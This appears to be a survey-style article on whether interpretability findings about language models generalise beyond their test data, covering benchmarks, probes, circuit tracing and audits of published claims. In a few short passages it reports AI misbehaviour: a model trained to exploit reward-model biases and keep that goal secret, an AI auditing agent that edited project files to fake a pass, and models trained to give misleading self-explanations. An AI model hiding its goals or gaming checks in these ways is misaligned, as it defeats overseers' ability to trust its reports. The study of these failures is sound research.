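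One team drew repeated samples from the training data and removed connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. Together with two changes to how the team chose connections, this gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. On colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the same method had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.14 of plain EAP-IG. Another team combined the scores of several existing methods and had the best CPR in all three settings it entered.

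Methods that did well on GPT-2 small often did not do well on other models. A third team's method, which traces whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, not far from the 0.72 for random circuits. The CMD for exact patching of single connections rose similarly, from 0.02 to 0.49. Both methods would have ranked among the best in tests on GPT-2 small alone, the usual model for IOI.

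Small differences between the entries and the older methods are hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues say all the scores come from the private test set, but those for the older methods match the scores MIB reports for its public set. For EAP on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the public score is 0.07 and the private score is 0.12, a larger difference than many of those between the top methods.

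The variable track had larger gains. Both entries extended DAS by passing the features through a nonlinear function during training, and one also added a small neural network. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler entry averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. It did no better than DAS on the carry-the-one variable.

Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method can learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. They cite work showing that non-linear methods can appear to locate almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. The added network is present only in training, which may limit this problem, and the simpler entry did about as well without it. Neither point rules the problem out, and the researchers ask for more controls. Testing on held-out examples would not be enough, because a network that had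 learned to compute a city's continent could do so for new examples too.

### What the splits leave out

None of MIB's splits holds out a whole task. A method can find a circuit using IOI sentences and then be tested only on other IOI sentences, so a good private score doesn't show that the circuit would work on passive sentences or prompts with both names repeated. For arithmetic, even the templates are the same. The scores mainly measure whether a method finds something that generalizes across examples of one task.

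Changing the format of a prompt can change the model's own accuracy. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all the public colour questions correctly with the usual answer letters, A to D, but only 52% when the team replaced them with random letters such as E, Z, F and L. A circuit for the usual format could not be expected to explain the model's behaviour on both. Researchers using an out-of-distribution split would therefore need to measure the model's behaviour again on the new prompts before scoring any circuit.

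Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to a narrow range of data. They deliberately combined two tasks that researchers had studied extensively, IOI and arithmetic, with two less-studied multiple-choice tasks. The best methods did worst on the science questions, the least artificial material in the benchmark, with CMDs on Llama-3.1 8B of 0.11 for the easier set and 0.18 for the harder one.

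The private test set prevents researchers from tuning directly on the final questions, but a team that submits many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one is still selecting on the private data. The risk of overfitting is greatest for the colour questions, which have only 50 private examples. Each question is worth two percentage points, and the score of a method that is right 80% of the time in general would vary by about six points from one sample of 50 to another. Several gaps between the shared task's variable methods and DAS on the colour questions are smaller than that.

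The variable track also leaves out every prompt pair on which the model makes a mistake. An explanation that fits only the model's successes can therefore get a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the track to cover failures, which would require an algorithm that also predicts the model's wrong answers.

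## How general a claim one dataset can support

A circuit's high score on MIB's private test set supports a claim about new examples of one task. A broader claim, for instance that the circuit is how the model identifies the recipient of a gift, needs other evidence. Researchers disagree about whether the narrower claim is a finished result or only a first step.

### The argument for general claims

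People usually want to explain a behaviour so they can predict or change what a model does on untested inputs. A model may have to name the recipient of a gift in far more sentences than a template can generate, such as passive sentences and stories with five characters. A circuit that has passed tests on only one template is still a hypothesis about the behaviour as a whole.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) criticizes most circuit research for tailoring its interpretations to one task and one model, which makes the results hard to use. Trott describes the disagreement using psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. He thinks interpretability is arguably nomothetic, and quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if features and circuits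 recur across models, researchers could catalogue them in something like a periodic table. If they mostly don't, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

A general claim based on one dataset may wrongly assume that a behaviour has a single explanation. People chose the category "naming the recipient", and a model may use different attention heads to do this in passive sentences. A general claim about one circuit would then be false, though several narrower claims could be true. The subject-verb agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found may be an example, since it worked with relative clauses but mostly failed after an adverb. Researchers could find that limit only by testing other sentences.

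### Explanations of a single prompt

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) took the narrowest approach, explaining how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, processed individual prompts. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The team wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

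In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks using a large dictionary of features, 30 million in the largest version for Haiku. Replacing the blocks with this network gives a model that is easier to interpret but often differs from the original. On a smaller test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

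For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the errors and copy the original model's attention patterns, so the substitute gives exactly the same output. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and drop the minor contributions. The result is an attribution graph, which in this case includes a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

The corrections apply only to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. For example, the line 6*x* − 9 equals *x*² at *x* = 3 and is close at 3.1 (9.60 against 9.61), but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Even on the original prompt, the substitute may respond differently from the real model when researchers change one of its features.

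Lindsey's team therefore tested the graph on Haiku itself. The model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. This is good evidence that the answer depends on a representation of the state. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the memorized shortcut contributes too.

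The researchers call their case studies existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on other prompts but say they can't guarantee it. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample.

A single example can still settle some questions. When Haiku wrote one rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word. This example is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead, but not to show that Haiku always plans its rhymes. Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan the others or their dictionary lacked the right features.

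Studying single prompts can also make a mechanism look less general than it is. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more specific features, so the same mechanism can appear as different features on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generality they detect as a lower bound. Finding different graphs for two prompts is only weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

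In one study, researchers tested a feature on many inputs, using a model that others had trained to cater to the known biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to keep this goal secret. In ordinary text, the feature responded almost only to descriptions of those biases. But it was active on all 100 short messages in chat format, whatever their subject, and on only one of the same messages without that format.

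A label based on ordinary text wouldn't have predicted this. Lindsey's team thinks the model represents the biases whenever it acts as a chatbot, though the feature's meaning could instead have changed, as with neuron 221 in BERT. In support of the team's view, suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that the model would begin one biased addition to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

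### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The number of prompts a claim covers is separate from the kind of evidence that supports it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss the evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Observations show which things occur together, interventions show what happens when researchers change something, and counterfactuals describe what would have happened on one particular input. The table applies the ladder to a model's refusals.

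| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model uses this layer to decide whether to refuse |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change would work on new jailbreaks |
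| A certain change would have made the model refuse one jailbroken prompt | The change works on that prompt | The change works on other prompts |

The bottom row has the strongest kind of causal evidence but covers only one prompt. The Dallas experiments are similar. The evidence for the truth probes that Liu's team trained on 41 datasets covers a broad range of inputs but is only correlational.

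In brain research too, finding information in a region does not show that the brain uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study in which researchers could read an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it. Similarly, a probe that works on every dataset would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

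Interventions can show that a mechanism affects a model's answer without showing that it is the only one that does. Suppose either of two pathways is enough to make a model say "Austin". When both are active, ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. If researchers instead start from a prompt on which both are inactive and activate one, the model says "Austin", and they might wrongly conclude that they have found the only mechanism.

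Real systems also adjust to interventions. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Language models can compensate within a single run, as GPT-2 small did when Wang's team ablated its name movers. The amount of compensation varies with the input, so the measured effect of an ablation depends on the prompts as well as on the component ablated.

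### When an average describes none of the prompts

Averages can mislead about a component's role, just as they hid reversals in the steering results of Tan's team. The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two cases its author came across. One was a steering vector for belief in gun rights, which worked smoothly on average but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples. The other was a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that seemed important for indirect object identification (IOI) but was involved only when the recipient's name came second.

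The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. It gives the fall in logit difference when a researcher ablates each of two features on four prompts.

| Prompt | Position of the recipient's name | Fall after ablating feature A | Fall after ablating feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | First | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Second | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Second | 0.8 | 1.8 |
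| Average | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.16 | 1.01 |

Features A and B both have an average effect of 1.0. That average describes feature A's effect well on every prompt, but it is wrong for feature B on all four, because B's effect is about 2 on half of the prompts and about 0 on the others. Saying "Feature B matters for IOI" would be true of the average but misleading about the model.

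Feature B's average effect also depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset. If *p* is the share of prompts with the recipient second, the average effect is 2*p*, so the same feature in the same model would average 0.2 in a dataset with 10% of such prompts and 1.8 in one with 90%. If ablating the feature also raised the logit difference by 0.5 on the other prompts, the average would be 2*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.2. A researcher with that mix might conclude that the feature does nothing.

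The post recommends reporting the variance along with the average, which would distinguish the two features. Variance doesn't explain why the prompts differ, but researchers can check a suspected cause, such as the order of the names, by measuring how much of the variance it accounts for. The author warns against trying many possible causes until one fits, or removing prompts until the variance is small, because either could produce a neat result by chance. A cause found by searching one set of prompts therefore needs a test on another.

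### Which mechanisms carry over to other models

A claim can also generalize too far across models. Trott argues that researchers must first say in what respect two models share a mechanism. A head in one model may do the same job as a head in another, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect to the same kinds of component, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. He treats doing the same job as the minimum requirement and the other four as additional points of comparison.

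He expects mechanisms to carry over more often if they operate on tokens and help predict the next one, rather than fit a concept that people defined in advance. It also helps if the operation can extend from exact matches to more abstract ones. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, meet both conditions. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar depths and stages of training, and always working with a head that attends to the previous token.

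Trott tested his approach on heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with different random starting weights. He ran the models on ten English stories at 16 points in training and recorded how much each head attended to the previous token.

Strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in nearly every model. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These numbers overstate the agreement somewhat, because curves that all start low and rise will correlate strongly anyway. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier. The layer in which the heads appeared varied much more than the timing, even between models that differed only in their starting weights.

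A claim that a head for this job appears after about two billion training tokens would usually hold in another Pythia model, but a claim that the head is in layer 3 often would not. Trott deliberately chose a simple mechanism and closely related models, since a theory of generalization should work at least there. He measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect predictions.

Hu and colleagues suggest that explanations often generalize better at a higher level of description. They cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. The indirect object identification (IOI) results on GPT-2 small showed the opposite, because the attention heads carried over to prompts that repeat both names but the three-step algorithm didn't. Researchers therefore can't assume that a more abstract claim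 will generalize better.

### Stating what a claim covers

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the exact quantity they are trying to measure, the interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. For the probe trained on plain statements about cities, truth and familiar pairings of names belong to the same class until tests on negated sentences distinguish them. The original finding therefore shows only that the probe detects truth or something that accompanies it in plain statements about cities.

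They also recommend borrowing from the theory of transportability, which describes when a causal effect measured in one setting should hold in another. For a steering vector, this would mean listing what has to stay the same between the multiple-choice questions used to make it and the free text where people want to use it.

One objection is that interpretability methods only need to work in practice. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks that stand in for a real goal and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Joshi's team replies that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would still fail at the real goal. The probes for harmful requests support this reply, because near-perfect held-out scores didn't show which probes would work on data from new sources. However, Google DeepMind's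 team made its training data less misleading without a formal causal analysis. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that others had already identified many of the problems they describe, so it is still unclear how well their framework predicts new failures.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu propose that researchers who make causal claims disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to show that a particular mechanism is the cause. Researchers who patch activations from one prompt into another, for example, assume that their circuit includes every relevant pathway, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that their metric captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues' misleading patch in the small network violated the second assumption.

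Under Lin and Liu's rule, a paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. It should list its assumptions in a numbered section, explain how to test each one or what evidence would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions would change if it were false. They take the practice from economics, where researchers routinely state such assumptions in causal studies.

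They apply the rule to the 2022 IOI study and say that it should have stated and tested the assumption that its circuit was complete. This is only partly fair, because Wang and colleagues did run a completeness test and reported the large gaps it found. But the rule would also have required them to say what those gaps meant for their main claim.

Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. Lin and Liu answer that papers can avoid the disclosure rule by describing their results without causal language. Researchers may also object that formal disclosure is premature. Lin and Liu reply that they are only asking researchers to state the assumptions their own experiments already require, not to adopt a particular theory. They concede that disclosure sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from a checklist.

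More seriously, none of the assumptions they list for activation patching concerns the choice of prompts. Researchers could disclose all of them without saying whether their circuit should work on passive sentences. They would also need to state the range of inputs it should work on, as Joshi's team recommends.

### One claim in three strengths

The Dallas result can be written as a claim about one prompt, about one kind of question, or about two-step questions in general.

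| Claim | Inputs it covers | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| On the Dallas prompt, Haiku's answer depends partly on features for Texas. | One prompt | Changing those features in the real model changes the answer as predicted |
| Haiku names the capital of a city's state by first representing the state. | Any city and any wording | The same test on new cities and wordings, with a result for each prompt |
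| Haiku answers two-step questions by first representing the intermediate answer. | Any subject | The same test on unrelated subjects, including questions for which a memorized shortcut is likely |

The experiments by Lindsey and colleagues support the narrowest claim. That claim needs the word "partly" because their graph also contains the shortcut. Dropping "partly" would require showing that the shortcut contributes nothing, which the graph contradicts.

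The middle claim needs many more prompts. Oakland is a second city, but the team used it to supply the California features, so it isn't an independent test. They also inserted features for other places, and those for places that weren't US states had to be inserted more strongly to change the answer. If a researcher tried the swap on 50 randomly chosen cities and it worked every time, a failure rate of up to about 6% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level, and other wordings would remain untested. A count of successes would be more useful than an average change in the logit difference, because a few cities with large effects could raise the average even if the swap had no effect on others.

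The broadest claim is probably false as written, because earlier studies that Lindsey and colleagues review found that language models only sometimes recall an intermediate fact. Changing "answers" to "sometimes answers" would make the claim true, but the Dallas prompt alone supports that version.

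## How far held-out testing has become standard practice

Experiments on the Dallas prompt alone show only that Haiku's answer to that prompt depends partly on features for Texas, so a researcher has to try other prompts to make a broader claim. Most interpretability researchers now check their findings on some examples they didn't use to develop them, but these usually come from the same source as the development examples. Follow-up papers now regularly report out-of-distribution tests, though no conference or laboratory appears to require them.

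### Probes and control tasks

Early researchers mostly examined single neurons by hand and described what they saw. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that more systematic methods followed in the second half of the 2010s. Many teams trained probes to find out whether a layer's activations contained, for example, a word's grammatical category or the length of a sentence. A probe is an ordinary classifier, so teams could follow the normal machine learning practice of training on one part of a dataset and reporting accuracy on the rest, and they have done this for about as long as they have used probes.

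A good held-out score doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from what the activations encode. A flexible probe can learn the task from the labels, using the activations only to identify the word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "run" always 4, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can get them right in new sentences only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

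Suppose a linear probe gets 95% of grammatical categories right and 70% of the random labels, while a larger neural network gets 96% and 92%. The network has the better held-out score, but its selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so its 96% is weaker evidence about the model being probed.

Control tasks test how well a probe can memorize, and their test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences. A probe could have high selectivity even if it detects familiar pairings of cities and countries instead of truth, because the activations contain information about familiarity.

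### Neuron explanations and circuits

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended in 2021 that researchers look at several datasets before interpreting a neuron. The method of scoring explanations that became popular in 2023 was narrower. OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, write a short explanation, and then use only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages. The score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations.

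This was a held-out test because the explainer hadn't seen those passages, but they came from the same body of text. The same kind of test, run only on Quora questions, would probably have confirmed the song-title label for BERT's neuron 221. Joshi and colleagues treat this kind of score as evidence only of association, and cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which explanations scored well even on random structure.

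Circuit researchers started with even less varied data. Wang's team found the IOI circuit on 15 templates and measured its faithfulness on the same ones. Later teams also used sets of very similar prompts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six circuit analyses from the literature, on tasks such as completing acronyms and comparing years. In one, each prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name what a certain box contains.

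Haklay's team tested one of the published labels on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, part of that model's IOI circuit, as a previous-token head. On 150 examples from the Pile, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be right for IOI prompts, but it doesn't describe what the head usually does.

The next table compares the usual held-out test for each type of finding with some of the early OOD tests.

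| Type of finding | Usual held-out test | Early OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Part of the same dataset, since the 2010s | Truth probes on a new subject and on negated statements (2023) |
| Neuron explanations | Unseen passages from the same text collection (2023) | Four text collections for one neuron (2021) |
| Circuits | New prompts from the same templates (2022) | Both names repeated (2022 and 2024), new templates (2025) |
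| Steering vectors | New questions in the same format (2023) | Free text (2023), changed instructions (2024) |
| Detectors made from SAE features | Unseen prompts from the same sources (2025) | New jailbreaks and translated sentences (2025) |

Azaria and Mitchell tested their own method on out-of-distribution data, as did Panickssery's team, but other researchers devised the negated statements on which the truth probes failed.

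### What the audits counted

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many interpretability papers report an out-of-distribution test. Researchers have audited other aspects of the papers, including their wording, their stated assumptions and whether their code runs.

For their February 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims, each a sentence quoted from one of 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They placed each claim's method and wording on the ladder of causation, and counted the claim as a potential overclaim if its wording was on a higher rung than its method. A linear probe provides evidence of association, the lowest rung, so a paper that uses one to show that "the model encodes X" is two rungs too high. Ablation is on the middle rung, so describing its result as "the circuit" is one rung too high.

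A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main set of ratings under human oversight. It found a gap in 99 of the 185 claims it could grade, or 53.5%. The team then gave seven models all 186 claims and the same instructions.

| Rater | Claims worded more strongly than the method allows |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
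| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |

The highest rate is almost twice the lowest. Opus 4.5's rate was 11.6 points lower here than in the main ratings, when it could look up papers and revise its work. In 47.8% of cases, all seven models agreed on whether a claim overreached. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This may overstate how reliable their judgments are, because the models probably learned from much of the same research literature and could have picked up the same habits from it.

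The rate also depends on how strictly one reads ordinary academic prose. The team graded "may encode" as if it said "encodes", and "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one. When they stopped counting the 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventional wording, the main figure fell to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures how a reader could misunderstand a claim, and ask people not to cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

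Joshi and colleagues list findings from a single distribution among the things that papers commonly overstate, but their audit score doesn't measure the range of inputs on which a finding was tested. A team could test a probe in five languages and still count as overclaiming for writing "encodes", while another could test a circuit on one template and pass by writing that ablating certain heads lowered the model's accuracy.

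In May 2026, Lin and Liu audited ten papers for the identification assumptions they want authors to disclose. None had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of them in passing, and four stated none explicitly. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true for the claim to follow.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover different methods, and they don't present the result as an estimate for the whole field. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one. One person coded all ten, and the coding was strict. It records no test that could have refuted the IOI study's claims, although Wang's team had tested the circuit for completeness.

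Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. But the coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. You can rarely tell from an abstract whether the main text has such a section, so the larger sample adds little to the first finding. The coders also agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the papers (kappa = 0.26).

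Reading a paper can't show whether its finding holds up when someone else tries it. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research, then tries the findings on a new model, new data or a related task. They gave it 30 projects, ten from human researchers and 20 from another AI agent. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, often because code didn't run, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, for example because the results didn't support a conclusion. The rates are high partly because a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the agent's runs.

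This audit comes closest to measuring out-of-distribution performance, but it doesn't give a rate for the published literature. An AI agent did two-thirds of the projects, and "new data" can mean more examples of the same kind. When the agent checked a finding on a new model, it sometimes tested only a high-level version, such as whether the early layers had the same function, because the models differed in size. The human experts considered this too little to show that a finding generalizes.

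### Guidelines and checklists proposed in 2026

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has no widely enforced standards and needs agreed ways of checking its work. As an example, they cite two teams that published contradictory accounts of how a small network performs the same mathematical operation. Both papers passed peer review. A third team later showed that each account was partly right, but that the two teams' experiments were not comparable.

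Several of their draft guidelines call for out-of-distribution tests. Under these guidelines, researchers should test an explanation on counterfactual inputs and held-out distributions, try a circuit on several sets of prompts and report how much the result changes, and evaluate steering on varied benchmarks. Other guidelines call for reporting negative results and for null baselines, such as running the same method on a network with random weights, which would expose the problem described in Heap's study.

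Lan and colleagues want researchers to debate and revise the guidelines on a shared website, where people could also post failed replications and small corrections that don't merit a paper. They cite as a precedent a 2001 biology standard for the minimum information researchers should report about experiments measuring gene activity. But the website depends on volunteers, and the team says it has not yet recruited them.

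Joshi and colleagues offer authors a one-page checklist. Most of it covers whether a claim's wording fits the method, but two entries concern the data. In one, authors list what they varied, such as templates, random starting points or types of ablation. In the other, they state the scope of the claim. The example given is subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small, which excludes other languages, larger models and other tasks. Authors could fill in both entries honestly without having run any out-of-distribution test, but readers could then see that none had been run.

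The framework that Barez and colleagues propose has five parts: whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether the results are stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. The stability part includes a test with new wording. A researcher rephrases each prompt several times, measures the effect *s* of intervening on the component for each version, and calculates

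consistency = 1 − (variance of *s*) ÷ (average of *s*²)

The final score is the average over all prompts. The table shows invented effects on four paraphrases of one prompt.

| Effects on the four paraphrases | Variance | Average of *s*² | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The consistency score is lower for components that matter for only some wordings, and it falls to zero when the effects cancel out, as they can with steering vectors. But Barez and colleagues define it by comparing the paraphrases with one another, not with the original prompt. A component with an effect of 3 on the original and 1 on every paraphrase would therefore score a perfect 1. Including the original among the paraphrases would partly fix this, but new subjects and situations would still need separate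 tests. The framework covers these only in its advice to check probes under different distributions.

Held-out testing is recommended but not generally required. Lin and Liu propose that three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, add their disclosure rule to the checklists that authors already complete. According to Bai and colleagues, the leading conferences already ask about matters such as statistical significance and the reproducibility of the main results. Benchmarks with private test sets, such as MIB, come closest to enforcing held-out testing, but only for teams that enter. Some laboratories run demanding tests of their own, as Google's researchers did before probes went into Gemini, but other laboratories are not required to do the same.

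### Cost and incentives

A single project can be checked in a few hours. The human experts in Bai's study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, including rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalized, and often more than 3.35 hours on the human-written ones. The AI agent usually took less than half an hour on the agent-written projects and about an hour on the human-written ones. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they had missed. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

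Larger tests take far more resources. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating a method on all five parts of their framework could be impractical in large studies, and Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive testing of the most advanced models to require too much compute. Lan's team also points to weak incentives, since researchers get ahead by publishing new results and get little credit for rechecking part of someone else's paper.

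### Choosing a fair test

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on studying how models train, gives a criterion for choosing the new data. On that data, the proposed mechanism should still apply, but shortcuts that could explain the same results should fail. Negated city statements, for example, meet this criterion.

To meet the criterion, a researcher must first think of the competing shortcut. Few people would guess that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for living rooms responds to English and not French, or that a probe for harmful requests might depend on whether a prompt is a question. Random paraphrasing is easier but may leave the shortcut in place.

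The criterion also assumes that researchers agree on where the mechanism should apply. Yao's agreement circuit stopped working when an adverb came before the verb. That result counts against a claim about subject-verb agreement, but not against a claim about verbs that directly follow a noun. A team that chooses the scope of its claim after seeing the result can excuse almost any failure. The checklist's last entry could prompt authors to write down the scope beforehand, which would make that harder.

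The same position paper cites Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), who found that common faithfulness metrics for explanations of a model's predictions can also mislead on data from outside the original domain. A low score there may reflect the metric more than the explanation, so the position paper recommends comparing it with the score of a random explanation.

### Finding the right answer to compare with

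Researchers can test truth probes only on statements they can label with confidence. Explanations of components are harder to test because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. A common substitute is to check whether a new method reproduces what human experts have published.

Haklay's team used a research agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed explanations, designed experiments to test them and revised them, using an average of 14.2 tool calls. A second model, GPT-5, then judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

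Neither result shows that the agent understood the circuits. Opus 4.1 appeared to have memorized at least one published analysis, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Some published descriptions, such as the label for the previous-token head, were incomplete, so an agent could lose marks for describing a component correctly.

The team therefore proposes a test that needs no expert answers. If two components have the same function, swapping one for the other should not change the result much. The test doesn't depend on published labels, but the choice of data still matters because components that are interchangeable on one set of prompts might not be on another.

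*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, uses models trained to give faithful explanations of their behaviour, misleading ones or none. It scores each interpretability method by how much it improves predictions of a model's behaviour on held-out inputs, compared with methods that use only the model's outputs. This comparison matters because an auditor can sometimes get the same information by asking the model. Researchers could use the same kind of score on inputs far from the development data, since they can check a prediction for any prompt by running the model.
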